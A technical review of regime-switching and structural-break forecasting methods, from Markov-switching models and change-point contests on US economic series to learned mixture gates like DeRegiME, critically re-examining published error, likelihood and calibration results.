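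The tiny share due to uncertainty about the current regime depends on how far apart the simulated regimes were. The paper calls 0.3 and 0.5 the values of a "variance parameter". If these are variances, the regimes were 3.7 or 2.8 standard deviations apart. If they are standard deviations, the regimes were 6.7 or 4 standard deviations apart. A forecaster who considers both regimes equally likely, sees one value and picks the more likely regime would be wrong 8% of the time at a distance of 2.8 standard deviations, and 0.04% of the time at 6.7. For Hamilton's regimes in US economic growth, which are 1.7 standard deviations apart, the forecaster would be wrong 20% of the time. Uncertainty about the current regime could therefore matter much more for real economic data than it did in these simulations.

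*Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (Lin, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 methods, from simple statistical rules to large pre-trained networks, and separated error due to unpredictability from error due to poor forecasting. It split expected squared error into the variance that remains for an evaluator who knows the generating process and the squared distance between the forecast and that evaluator's mean. When regimes switched more often, 14 of the 24 methods had larger errors even though their forecasts were closer to the evaluator's mean, so the errors alone would have wrongly suggested that these methods had become worse.

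These counts come from only ten random seeds, so Lin and colleagues retested four of the methods on three new batches. Long-horizon forecasts again moved closer to the evaluator's mean, but a prediction about short horizons failed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the methods were approaching the series' long-run average, which is a better forecast when regimes change quickly.

### When knowing the regime changes the forecast

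Krolzig derived how much switching adds to a point forecast. For a series with regime means μ_1 and μ_2, overall mean μ̄ and autoregressive coefficient α, the best forecast h steps ahead is

μ̄ + α^h (y_t − μ̄) + (μ_1 − μ_2)(ρ^h − α^h)(w_1 − π_1)

Here w_1 is the filtered weight on regime 1, π_1 is that regime's long-run share, and ρ = p_11 + p_22 − 1. The gap between the regime's forecast probability and π_1 is multiplied by ρ at each step ahead. The first two terms are an ordinary linear forecast, and the third is the effect of switching. The third term is zero if ρ equals α, even though the regimes are then partly predictable.

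In Bessec and Bouabdallah's version with switching means and the more persistent second regime, ρ is 0.8, α is 0.2 and π_1 is 0.75. The third term adds 0.3 to the one-step forecast if the first regime certainly holds and subtracts 0.9 if the second does, so the benefit of knowing the regime comes mostly from the quarter of the time that the series spends in the second. Eight steps ahead, the term subtracts 0.25 instead of 0.9. A fitted linear model also captures part of the regimes' persistence through its own lags, which narrows the gap further.

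Krolzig tested this with 1,000 series generated from Hamilton's estimated model of US output growth. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast errors. The threshold model picks its regime from a past value of the series.

| Forecaster | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching model with true parameters | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Switching model, estimated | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
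| Linear model, estimated | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Threshold model, estimated | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

With the true parameters, the switching model's one-step errors are about 5% smaller than the linear model's. Estimating the parameters removes more than half of that advantage. Estimation error is therefore large compared with the gain from switching, even if it is a small share of the total error, as Bessec and Bouabdallah found.

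On real data even this small advantage disappeared. Krolzig estimated Hamilton's model on US output from 1952 to 1984 and forecast 1985 to 1996, and the linear model did slightly better overall. Since the switching model forecasts better when the data really follow it, he suspected that a structural break after 1984 explained the result. A version with three regimes forecast the period from the 1990–91 recession onwards much better than a linear model. However, the evidence for a third regime came from studies whose data ran past 1984, so the choice of model probably benefited from hindsight.

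### Reweighting past observations when the regimes are unclear

A switching model without autoregressive terms forecasts with a weighted average of past observations. The standard method estimates each regime's mean by weighting every observation by its probability of belonging to that regime, then averages these means using the mixture weights. *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* (Boot and Pick, 2014) instead derives the observation weights that minimise expected squared error.

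If the regimes are known, the standard method uses only observations from the regime being forecast. The optimal weighting also includes observations from the other regimes, which adds some bias but lowers the variance. When 5 of 50 observations come from the regime being forecast, this reduces the expected squared error by 15% if the two regimes have equal means, but by only 0.8% if their means are two standard deviations apart.

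The choice of method matters more when the regimes are uncertain. Suppose regimes A and B have means of 0 and 2, and a panel of experts gives B a probability of 0.8 on half the dates and 0.2 on the rest. If the experts are calibrated, observations average 1.6 on the first set of dates and 0.4 on the second. The standard method estimates regime means that are too close together, 0.64 and 1.36, so when the experts next give B a probability of 0.8, it forecasts 1.22 instead of 1.6. With enough data, Boot and Pick's weights produce the correct forecast.

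In their calculations the squared error falls by up to 11.3%, and the advantage persists however large the sample. This result depends on treating the probabilities as given from outside the model. A model's own smoothed probabilities already reflect each observation, so if the parameters are right, they do not pull the estimated means together. With enough data, the standard forecast from a correct switching model approaches the true conditional mean, which has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast. Any gain over the standard forecast must therefore come from samples too small to estimate the model well.

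Boot and Pick ran 10,000 replications with samples of 50 and 100 observations. The table gives the ratio of the squared error with the optimal weights to that of the standard method, for two regimes with equal variances and 100 observations. The chance of a switch was 0.02 per period, as in the earlier two-regime example. The columns group the samples by how unclear the regimes were, from 0, where every observation's regime is certain, to 1, where the regime probabilities never change.

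| Distance between means (standard deviations) | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.013 | 1.019 | 1.024 |
| 2 | 1.005 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.920 | 0.892 |

The optimal weights make forecasts worse when the regimes are close together, and the harm grows as the regimes become less clear. Their best result, a reduction of almost 11%, occurs when the regimes are far apart but hard to identify. That combination should be rare when regimes last 50 periods on average, and it may occur mainly in samples where the estimation has gone wrong.

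Boot and Pick also forecast US output growth over 124 quarters from 1983 to 2014. The standard switching forecast had almost exactly the same squared error as a linear model. Two versions of the optimal weights reduced that error by 3% and 4%, a significant improvement on the standard weights but not on the linear model.

In *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions*, Cavicchioli (2024) extended the method to multiple series and tested it on pairs of series with two regimes, using 5,000 replications. When the means and variances switched and samples had 200 observations, the optimal weights changed the squared error by between −9% and +4%, increasing it in three of nine designs. With 1,000 observations, they reduced it in all nine, by 1% to 17%. When the autoregressive coefficients also switched, the reported reduction reached 95%. That seems unlikely to be a real improvement on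 a well-estimated switching forecast, which should be close to the best possible with 1,000 observations. The larger gains probably reflect how the standard forecast was estimated or how the errors were calculated.

### Scoring the whole distribution

All these comparisons use squared or absolute errors, which reveal little about calibration. In the example of calm and turbulent periods, knowing the regime improves the intervals but not the point forecast. *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (2025) warns that intervals can become badly miscalibrated when regimes change, even if point errors stay small.

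Krolzig's simulations support the same conclusion. The errors of every model were clearly not normal, so he advises against using a linear model with normal shocks for intervals, although its point forecasts were nearly as good. *Regime-Switching Density Forecasts Using Economists' Scenarios* (2021) describes density forecasting as a new opportunity for switching models, given their mixed record on point forecasts.

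In *Rollcast*, Vercellino (2026) scored whole forecast distributions against those of an ideal forecaster who knows the generating process and its hidden state. Rollcast is a mixture with a learned gate and components built around simple summaries of recent values, such as their mean, median and extremes. Vercellino trained it on 300 observations from each of eight processes, with 250 replications per process, and forecast one to six steps ahead. The last two columns of the table show Rollcast's result divided by the ideal forecaster's.

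| Process | Coverage of 90% intervals | Relative width | Relative CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal autoregression, no regimes | 86.8% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Markov switching | 86.1% | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Break in variance | 85.5% | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Average of all eight | 86.2% | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Coverage is slightly too low everywhere, including on the series without regimes, so switching is not the main reason for the shortfall. Coverage also falls with the horizon, from 89.8% one step ahead to 84.0% six steps ahead. On switching data, Rollcast's intervals are wider than the ideal ones and its CRPS is 29% worse, a problem that is not visible in the coverage figures. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no real forecaster knows the hidden regime.

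Vercellino pools coverage over both regimes. Because the true regime is known in a simulation, coverage could also be checked separately in each regime, as *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) does for methods that set intervals from past errors.

In the variance-break test, the standard deviation of the shocks rose from 0.6 to 2.0. One-step 90% intervals based on the old volatility would have covered only about 38% of outcomes, so Rollcast had mostly adapted. But the first forecast came 25 observations after the break, and the test does not show how the intervals performed during that period.

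Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, also gave the methods time to adapt to a break when they compared TimesFM-3, a large pre-trained forecasting model from Google, with classical methods. In one of their nine processes, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise 70% of the way through the history, which leaves between about 7 and 60 observations after the break, depending on the length of the series. They placed the break there because no method, they argue, can forecast one that comes after the forecast date. A forecast distribution can still give such a break a probability, as Pesaran and colleagues' model does, even though its timing can't be forecast. Simulations could test that probability by starting the forecasts before the break and scoring the first few outcomes after it.

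## Forecasting contests on economic data

Nobody knows the true regimes of a real economy, but researchers can still check which methods would have forecast it best. At successive past dates, they fit each model only to earlier data and score its forecasts of what followed.

### Sixty US series

Bauwens and colleagues ran the broadest such contest for change-point models. They used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011, including output, prices, interest rates and employment. They forecast from 1980 onward, over 127 quarters or 381 months, and re-estimated every model each period.

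One group of models described breaks explicitly. It included the model of Pesaran and colleagues, a version of Koop and Potter's with geometric durations, one by Giordani and Kohn in which the coefficients and the volatility can break at different times, and models whose parameters drift every period. The other group consisted mostly of autoregressions, fitted either to all past data or to a rolling window of the last three to ten years. The paper calls these "no-break" models, but a rolling window does respond to breaks, because data from before a break eventually drop out of it. The group also included a model with a drifting mean and volatility.

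The contest scored forecasts by root mean squared error, which measures the accuracy of the point forecast, and by average predictive likelihood, which depends on the forecast density at the outcome. For each series, the table compares the best model in one group with the best in the other.

| Data and horizon | Break model had the smaller error | Average difference in error | Break model had the higher likelihood | Average difference in likelihood |
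|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 33 of 39 | −1.3% | 8 of 39 | −3.5% |
| Quarterly, 4 quarters | 31 of 39 | −1.9% | 7 of 39 | −6.5% |
| Monthly, 1 month | 14 of 21 | −0.7% | 1 of 21 | −5.9% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 14 of 21 | −0.9% | 0 of 21 | −16.3% |

Break models usually had slightly smaller point errors than their competitors, but they usually lost on likelihood by larger margins. Bauwens and colleagues report that none of these average differences is statistically significant, but their test wrongly divides each average by the standard deviation across series instead of the standard error, which is about six times smaller for 39 series. Correcting this changes the t-statistic for one-quarter-ahead point errors from −0.8 to −4.9 and the one for likelihoods from −0.6 to −3.9. The corrected figures overstate the evidence somewhat because many of the series move together.

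A bigger problem is that the comparison uses winners chosen after the results were known. For quarterly data, the break group had ten entries and the other group seven, so a break model would come first about 59% of the time even if all 17 were equally good. A forecaster in 1980 would also have had to choose one model without knowing which would win.

The appendix allows a fairer comparison, between Pesaran and colleagues' model and a plain autoregression with the same single lag, fitted to all past data. One quarter ahead, the break model had the smaller error in 17 series and the larger in 15, and the two were equal to the published precision in seven. Against the same autoregression, the version of Koop and Potter's model had the smaller error in 15 series and the larger in 17, with seven ties. Most of the advantage on point error therefore comes from choosing among the break models after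 the results are known.

No method was best throughout. One quarter ahead, one of the two change-point models had the smallest error for 11 series, Giordani and Kohn's model for 12, and a drifting-parameter model for ten. Some models did well on one series but failed badly on another. A version of Giordani and Kohn's model had about eight times the plain autoregression's error for new manufacturing orders. For the monthly Treasury bill rate, the Koop and Potter model had an error of 0.657, against 0.052 for the plain autoregression, although Bauwens and colleagues write that they found no evidence of break models harming forecasts of individual series.

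### Why the two scores disagree

If two models have similar point forecasts but different likelihoods, the difference must come mostly from the spread of their forecast distributions. Bauwens and colleagues give this explanation, but in a note left in their November 2013 manuscript, they ask whether the results support it.

The autoregression fitted to a five-year rolling window had the best one-quarter-ahead likelihood in 12 of the 39 quarterly series, more than any other single model. In nine of those 12, its point forecasts were worse than those of the same autoregression fitted to all the data, so its higher likelihood must have come from the shape or width of its distributions.

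The breaks in this period may explain the result. About three quarters of the series had at least one, and the error variance changed more than any other parameter. Many series became less volatile between 1980 and 1986, just after the forecasts began. By the end of the decade, a five-year window no longer includes the volatile years, whereas a model fitted to all the data still does. A change-point model can detect the less volatile regime, but it still gives some probability to another break, which might bring back the high volatility.

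This allowance for a future break lowers the average score when no break occurs. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster puts 5% of the weight on a new regime with standard deviation 5. The average density at the outcome falls by 3.6%, and the average log score falls by 0.025. If a break then produces a value of 5, the forecast density at that value is 0.0024 with the allowance and 0.0000015 without it.

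The benefit of that caution depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, it gains 7.4 points when a break occurs, enough to offset the losses from about 290 quiet periods. Under average density, it gains only 0.0024, less than the 0.010 it loses in a single quiet period. A contest scored by average density would therefore hardly ever reward forecasters for allowing for a break.

The paper describes its likelihood score in one place as an average of densities and in another as an average of log densities. The published figures are probably averages of densities, though they could also be average log scores converted back into densities. The percentages only make sense for a positive quantity, and for changes in the dollar–pound exchange rate, the errors are large enough that average log densities are almost certainly negative. The ratio of a better score to a worse one would then be below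 1, but the table shows the winning break model 12% ahead.

If the reported scores are plain averages of predictive density, they favour overconfidence. In the example, a calibrated forecast with standard deviation 1 has an average density of 0.28. Halving the stated standard deviation raises this to 0.36, although the log score falls from −1.42 to −2.23. Rolling windows may therefore have won some comparisons because their intervals were too narrow. The contest does not report the coverage or PIT values that would show whether this happened.

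From 2007 on, a period that includes the financial crisis, the average difference in likelihood between break and non-break models disappeared for quarterly series, as one would expect if caution helps in turbulent times. But non-break models still did better in 63% of those series and in 95% of the monthly ones. In the monthly series, their advantage was 8% at a one-month horizon and 11% at twelve months.

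The break models' densities also depended on their priors. A tighter prior on the coefficients lowered the Koop and Potter model's likelihood four quarters ahead by 13% on average, but barely changed that of Pesaran and colleagues' model. Bauwens and colleagues used the same priors for all sixty series and forced coefficients and variance to break together in the two change-point models. They suggest that tailoring these choices to each series could improve the forecasts.

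### Treasury bills over five years

Allowing for future breaks should help most at long horizons, where a break before the target date is more likely. Pesaran and colleagues tested this on the three-month US Treasury bill rate. They estimated their model on data up to December 1997 and forecast each of the next sixty months from that single date. They compared a forecast that assumed the current regime would last with a composite forecast that allowed for new breaks.

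| Method | Root mean squared error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Composite, allowing for new breaks | 1.37 |
| Last regime continues | 1.58 |
| Five-year rolling window | 2.00 |
| Discounted least squares | 2.04 |
| All past data | 2.06 |

The paper also reports how often the actual rate fell in the lowest or highest 5% of the forecast distribution, which should happen in 10% of months. It happened in 35% of months for the forecast without new breaks and 18% for the composite. The composite's 90% intervals therefore covered about 82% of outcomes, compared with 65% for the forecast without new breaks.

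The composite's advantage came entirely from the last two years. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and the forecast without new breaks missed in 16 of the 24 months of 2001 and 2002, while the composite never missed. The published percentages imply that in the first three years the composite missed in 11 of 36 months and the forecast without new breaks in five. Allowing for breaks helped most at the longest horizons, but the paper does not discuss the composite's worse record before rates fell.

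All sixty forecasts share a starting date, and interest rates change slowly, so the test provides little more than one observation of how the model handles a break. The larger contest tested shorter horizons over many starting dates from 1980 on. For the same interest rate, Pesaran and colleagues' model had an error about 2% larger than the plain autoregression's twelve months ahead in monthly data, and about 1% smaller four quarters ahead in quarterly data. Bauwens and colleagues used different priors and did not forecast five years ahead, so their results don't contradict the original test, but the results offer little support for using the model at horizons of a year or less.

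### Regimes taken from stress-test scenarios

When past data contain few regimes, economists' judgement can help describe others. Moramarco (2021), in *Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts*, forecasts US GDP growth with Markov-switching models and takes some of their regimes from scenarios that the Federal Reserve wrote for its 2015 to 2018 bank stress tests. These tests assess, among other things, whether banks could survive a severe recession.

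In each model, the regime determines the intercept and the variance, while the autoregressive coefficients stay the same. A "view" consists of a number of regimes and a prior for the model's parameters. Some views are vague, and others use the Federal Reserve's scenarios to say what each regime should look like. The forecast is a mixture of mixtures:

f(y) = Σ_v π_v Σ_k w_{k,v} f_{k,v}(y)

Here π_v is the weight on view v, w_{k,v} is the probability of regime k under that view, and f_{k,v} is the corresponding component.

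Moramarco chooses the weights on the views in two ways. The first combines the finished forecasts using the weights that would have worked best in the past. The second uses Bayesian averaging and adjusts the views' prior probabilities according to past forecasts. Because Bayesian weights tend to concentrate on one view, the second method may have to give that view a very low prior probability to keep the others in the forecast.

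"Worked best" can mean the highest average log score or the PIT values closest to uniform. Aiming directly for uniform PIT values is unusual, and it could produce forecasts that are calibrated on average but wrong within each regime, like the fixed interval in the example of calm and turbulent periods. Moramarco therefore also tests whether PIT values are independent over time, with one test based on their level and one on their squares, which should reveal changes in volatility that the forecast ignores.

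The combined forecasts had well-behaved PIT values by several criteria, better than those of several alternatives, and their log scores were about as good as the best alternative's. The weights were based only on earlier forecasts, so the good calibration was not simply a result of fitting them to the test data. This is the most encouraging calibration result among these contests, but it covers a single series, and tests over a whole evaluation period are weak evidence of calibration in the first quarters after a break.

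### Regimes defined after the event

The Federal Reserve wrote those scenarios after the financial crisis of 2008–09. Forecasts of earlier quarters that use them therefore draw on knowledge that no forecaster had at the time, even if every parameter comes from past data. Forecasts of quarters after the scenarios appeared don't have this problem.

Adding an extra regime for the pandemic months of 2020 raises the same issue. Such a regime can help estimation by stopping a few extreme values from distorting the other regimes. But an analyst who adds it afterwards already knows when the disruption began and roughly how extreme it was.

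Hamilton's two-regime model of US growth illustrates the size of this advantage. Suppose that after a long expansion, annualised growth in one quarter is −30%. With a 7% weight on recession, the model's log score for that quarter is about −45. If an analyst adds a regime centred on −30 with a standard deviation of 5 and assigns the quarter to it, the log score rises to −2.5. Over 127 quarters, that one change raises the average log score by 0.33, twice the gain from always knowing the regime in the calm and turbulent example.

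Part of this gain was available in advance. A forecaster who had always kept 0.5% of the weight on a regime with mean 0 and standard deviation 30 would have scored about −10, and would have lost about 0.005 points in each ordinary quarter. The remaining 7.6 points come from knowing the date and size of the fall. A fair contest would therefore fix the extra regime and its probability before the pandemic data arrive. After the first extreme months, a forecaster could reasonably add a regime, but only forecasts for later months should be scored with it.

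### The case for adapting quickly instead

All these models assume that breaks follow a pattern that past data can reveal. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry reject this assumption as a basis for forecasting. Pesaran and colleagues cite them for the view that structural breaks are the main source of forecast failure. In Clements and Hendry's work, including later work with Jennifer Castle, the most damaging breaks are unforeseen shifts in the mean.

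Their argument starts with how different breaks affect a forecast. Take the model y_t = μ + ρ(y_{t−1} − μ) + e_t, where μ is the long-run mean and e_t is a shock with variance σ². A change in σ² leaves the point forecast right on average, as in the earlier example, and a change in ρ does little harm while the series is near its mean. But if the mean moves from μ to μ + δ, every one-step forecast is off by (1 − ρ)δ on average until the forecaster changes the equation.

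If new laws, wars or discoveries cause such shifts, past breaks reveal little about the date or direction of the next one, so no method can avoid the first forecast error after it. A forecaster can still soon correct the forecasts without knowing what happened. On this view, a sophisticated model of breaks adds parameters to estimate and still can't adjust without evidence of the new regime, while a simple correction works whether or not that regime resembles an old one.

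Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the model above, the corrected forecast is

μ + ρ(y_T − μ) + [y_T − μ − ρ(y_{T−1} − μ)] = y_T + ρ(y_T − y_{T−1})

The old mean cancels out, so its error no longer affects the forecast. The result is the same as forecasting the change in the series instead of its level, which is why differencing also protects against a shift in the mean.

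The correction adds variance because the latest error contains a shock as well as the effect of the break, and the correction carries that shock into the next forecast. The corrected forecast has an expected squared error of 2σ², compared with σ² + (1 − ρ)²δ² without the correction. Correcting therefore reduces the expected squared error only if (1 − ρ)δ is larger than σ in absolute value. In the earlier example of a break in mean, with ρ = 0.5, δ = 2 and σ = 1, the two are equal and the correction gains nothing one step ahead. When there has been no break, the correction doubles the expected squared error.

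Methods that rely more on recent data offer a compromise. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) express the usual choices as different weights on past observations. An expanding window weights all observations equally, a rolling window uses only the last w, and a post-break window starts at the estimated date of the last break. Discounted least squares multiplies the weight by λ for each step back in time. With λ at 0.95, the value Pesaran and colleagues used, an observation loses half its weight in about 14 periods.

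The table shows the trade-off for a series that varies around its mean with standard deviation 1 and no autocorrelation. After 100 observations, the mean jumps from 0 to 2. The entries are expected squared errors in forecasting the next value, and the lowest possible value is 1.

| Forecast | Before the break | After 1 new value | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all data | 1.01 | 4.93 | 4.64 | 3.79 |
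| Average of last 20 values | 1.05 | 4.66 | 3.30 | 1.05 |
| Average of last 4 values | 1.25 | 3.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Last value | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If a break of this size came every 50 periods, the average squared error would be about 1.6 with a 20-value window, 1.4 with a four-value window and 2.1 with only the last value. The best window is therefore short, but longer than one value. Its length depends on the size and frequency of breaks, which the forecaster has to guess from the past.

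A regime mixture given both means in advance does better on this break. In the earlier two-regime example, its expected squared error was 3.81 after one new value and 1.04 after three. But when the series moved to an unknown regime with a mean of 6, the mixture's error stayed at about 17. A forecast equal to the last value would return to an error of 2 after one observation. Clements and Hendry's argument is therefore stronger for new regimes than for recurring ones.

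The contests show that short estimation windows can add enough variance to make forecasts less accurate. For the 39 quarterly series of Bauwens and colleagues, the five-year window had a smaller one-quarter point error than the full-sample autoregression in only four, and its error was typically about 8% larger. At four quarters, the short window did far worse on some series, with an error 88% larger for unemployment and more than fifty times as large for banks' non-borrowed reserves. A coefficient estimated from twenty observations can make forecasts explode as the horizon lengthens. Ten-year windows were safer but still beat the full sample in only ten series.

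The contest is not a decisive test of Clements and Hendry's approach, because it did not include intercept correction and Bauwens and colleagues had already converted most of the series to growth rates or differences. That conversion turns a shift in a series' level into a single unusual value, so every model already had much of the protection that differencing provides. The remaining breaks were mainly in variance, which may also explain why modelling them improved point forecasts so little.

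Breaks in variance matter a great deal for probabilities, however, and the quick corrections produce only a point forecast. A forecaster who switches to the last value but keeps the old model's 90% interval of ±1.64 will cover only about 76% of outcomes in quiet times, because the error now has a variance of 2. Restoring 90% coverage requires widening the interval to ±2.33, and if the variance has changed, the forecaster needs a separate rule for updating it.

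Pesaran and colleagues accept that using only data since the last break should work well when the current regime has lasted long enough to estimate its parameters and a new break is unlikely. They expect it to fail when breaks are frequent or the forecast horizon is long. When there are few observations from the new regime, their model pulls the estimates towards the typical values of past regimes, which reduces the variance that short windows add. It also assigns a probability to future breaks, which adapting quickly after a break cannot do.

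The two approaches are partly compatible. For a series like the one in the table, the forecast from Adams and MacKay's run-length method is close to a weighted average over windows of every length, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to choose one window length for both quiet times and breaks.

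## Benchmark tests of learned gates

Adams and MacKay's method needs a stated chance of a break and a prior for the regime that follows. A learned gate needs neither, because it learns from examples which component suits which recent data. Researchers mostly test such gates on benchmarks, which are standard datasets used to compare models, and report an average score for each. In *DeRegiME*, Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026) report a log score 20.3% better than the strongest alternative they tried. Most of that figure comes from how they averaged it, and the rest is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts just after a break.

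### Stick-breaking weights and regimes of uncertainty

DeRegiME has 16 candidate regimes and divides the weight among them by stick-breaking. A neural network reads a window of past data and computes a score γ_k for every regime except the last. Each score becomes a share between 0 and 1, v_k = 1/(1 + exp(−γ_k)), and the regimes take their shares in turn from whatever weight is left:

w_k = v_k (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_{k−1})

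The last regime gets the remainder. With four regimes and shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the early shares are large, the later regimes get almost no weight, so the model can use far fewer than 16 regimes. No weight is exactly zero, so Wood and colleagues count a regime as active if its average weight exceeds 1%.

DeRegiME's regimes share one central forecast and differ mainly in how uncertain it is, whereas the regimes in Hamilton's model of US growth have different means. Each DeRegiME regime has its own Student-t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal, and the width and tail fatness vary between regimes. A regime here is therefore a class of forecasts with similar errors, and not necessarily a stretch of time.

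A Gaussian process then corrects the central forecast. This method assumes that similar situations produce similar errors, and it measures similarity with a function called a kernel. For two situations a and b, DeRegiME uses

K(a, b) = Σ_k w_k(a) w_k(b) K_k(a, b)

where K_k is the kernel for regime k. Errors in one situation affect the correction in another only if both give weight to the same regime. If there are two regimes and all the weight moves from one to the other at a certain date, the formula describes a structural break, and errors from before that date no longer affect later corrections.

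This design suits breaks in variance better than breaks in mean. A regime can shift the central forecast only by a small constant, so the network must handle most changes of level. A normalisation step helps by subtracting the mean of each input window and dividing by its standard deviation, but it adapts slowly. If the standard deviation of an uncorrelated series triples, 24 new values raise the standard deviation of a 336-value window, the usual length in these tests, by only 25%. Without any other adjustment, 90% intervals would then cover about 51% of outcomes, so the gate and the rest of the network must make most of the adjustment.

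The weights also depend on the forecast horizon. In a Markov-switching model, the transition matrix determines how today's weights fade towards their long-run values. DeRegiME computes separate weights for each step ahead directly from the input window, so it can give a turbulent regime most of the weight tomorrow and little in three weeks. For the Nasdaq share index, the one-day weights stayed fairly stable through the COVID-19 crash, while the 24-day weights shifted around the crash and the rebound. However, the model does not link the 24 forecasts into one path, so it cannot give the probability that turbulence will last the whole period.

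### What the 20% improvement consists of

Wood and colleagues used ten datasets. Four are records from electricity transformers (the ETT series), and the others cover electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, illness and the Nasdaq index. They tested the models on the last 20% of each dataset, forecasting 24 steps ahead. To isolate the effect of the forecast distribution, they combined each method of producing one with the same three encoders (PatchTST, DLinear and TimeMixer), which are the networks that summarise the input window. They trained every combination from three random starting points (seeds).

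The strongest alternative was a plain head, an output layer that predicts a single Student-t distribution for each step ahead. The table compares its scores with DeRegiME's, averaged over the three encoders. The third column, calculated from the published scores, gives the gain in log score itself.

| Dataset | Gain in log score (%) | Gain in log score (points) | Gain in CRPS (%) | Encoders with which the plain head had the better log score |
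|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 101.8 | 0.131 | 2.3 | 0 of 3 |
| ETTh2 | 27.8 | 0.024 | 0.4 | 0 of 3 |
| Weather | 20.6 | 0.088 | 5.9 | 1 of 3 |
| Electricity | 17.4 | 0.116 | 11.6 | 1 of 3 |
| ETTm1 | 12.7 | 0.044 | 2.9 | 0 of 3 |
| Traffic | 11.7 | 0.034 | 3.8 | 1 of 3 |
| Illness | 6.1 | 0.137 | −0.7 | 1 of 3 |
| ETTh1 | 2.6 | 0.018 | 1.2 | 2 of 3 |
| Nasdaq | 1.4 | 0.013 | 1.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Exchange rates | 1.2 | 0.007 | 0.8 | 1 of 3 |
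| Average | 20.3 | 0.061 | 3.0 | 8 of 30 in total |

ETTm2 accounts for half of the 20.3% average gain. Without it, the average is about 11%. In absolute terms, the gain on ETTm2 was no larger than the gain on illness, which counts as only 6.1%. The percentages differ because each gain is divided by the plain head's score, which was close to zero on ETTm2 and about 2 on illness.

A log score has no natural zero, so percentage changes in it mean little. With the TimeMixer encoder, the negative log predictive density on ETTm2 fell from −0.106 to −0.301, an improvement of more than 180%. Changing the units so that every value was ten times larger would divide each density by ten and raise both scores by 2.30, and the same forecasts would then show an improvement of 9%.

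The average gain of 0.061 points doesn't depend on the units and means that DeRegiME assigned the outcomes about 6% more density than the plain head did, on geometric average. In the example of calm and turbulent periods, always knowing the regime added 0.15 points. DeRegiME's gain is therefore useful but modest, in line with its 3.0% improvement in CRPS, for which percentages are meaningful.

Even this gain varied across datasets. With PatchTST, the encoder in the paper's main results, the plain head had the better log score on three of the ten datasets. With TimeMixer, it had the better log score on four, and the average CRPS gain was zero. An alternative that forecasts quantiles has no log score because it produces no density, but with PatchTST its CRPS on traffic was 21% lower than DeRegiME's.

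Wood and colleagues put the uncertainty at 5 percentage points for the 20.3% and 40 for the ETTm2 figure. These margins reflect only differences between training runs, not the choice of datasets or test periods. Some of the gain may come from differences in training settings. The plain head used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to prevent overfitting, but DeRegiME did not. DeRegiME also used batches four times as large and trained for at least 50 passes through the data before early stopping could begin.

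### Which parts of the model matter

Using PatchTST, Wood and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DeRegiME and measured how much worse the negative log predictive density became. The last two rows of the table show the same comparison for the plain heads, using the published scores.

| Version | Average worsening |
|---|---|
| One kernel and no regimes | 73.6% |
| Same width and tails for all regimes | 8.3% |
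| Softmax gate instead of stick-breaking | 3.4% |
| Gated mixture of normal distributions, without the Gaussian process | 23.8% |
| Gated mixture of Student-t distributions, without the Gaussian process | 23.8% |
| One normal distribution | about 41% |
| One Student-t distribution | about 11% |

The 73.6% is weak evidence that regimes are essential, because the version without them did far worse than a single Student-t distribution with no Gaussian process. Two other heads with one kernel also had worse log scores than the plain Student-t head on all ten datasets. The regimes probably help so much because a Gaussian process with one kernel works badly here and they correct for that. The gain over a good simple forecast is much smaller.

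The mixtures without a Gaussian process are closest to an ordinary learned gate. A mixture of normal distributions did better than a single normal, but a mixture of Student-t distributions did worse than a single Student-t. Much of a mixture's benefit in these tests may therefore come from its fatter tails, which a single Student-t also has, without any regimes. These averages have the same weakness as the headline figure, because a change of 0.01 counts as 19% on ETTh2, where DeRegiME's score is 0.052.

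The choice of gate made little difference. Results were 3.4% worse with a softmax gate than with stick-breaking, but the uncertainty is 4.3 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Stick-breaking may still make the regimes easier to count. Giving each regime its own width and tails had a clearer benefit. Results were 8.3% worse without them, with an uncertainty of 4.1 points.

Wood and colleagues also tried a penalty for spreading weight across regimes, like the one in *MODE*, so that each forecast would rely on a single regime. The penalty produced cleaner regimes and more visible switches, but it made the forecasts worse, so they left it out. A clear history of regimes in a chart of the weights is therefore not a sign of better probabilities.

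### Gate changes and known events

The paper contains no coverage figures or PIT values for DeRegiME. According to its appendix, the released code can plot coverage separately for each dominant regime, but the appendix contains no results from these plots. The plots would be a good test because the gate uses only past data, so it groups forecasts before the outcomes are known. A better log score can't replace this check, because a forecaster can beat a rival on log score and still issue intervals that are too narrow.

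Wood and colleagues argue that the regimes are meaningful, using charts in which changes in the weights coincide with known events. The weights for the British pound shifted abruptly when the eurozone debt crisis began. In the illness data, a regime with fat tails became active during outbreaks.

A match of this kind doesn't show that the gate anticipated anything. The weights at each date depend only on a window of earlier data, whereas smoothed weights also use later observations. But once a crisis has begun, the window contains its first large movements, and a gate that responds to them has only detected the crisis. A delay of several days is invisible on a chart that spans years, even though the old intervals fail during those days. The paper does not measure how long before or after each event the weights moved.

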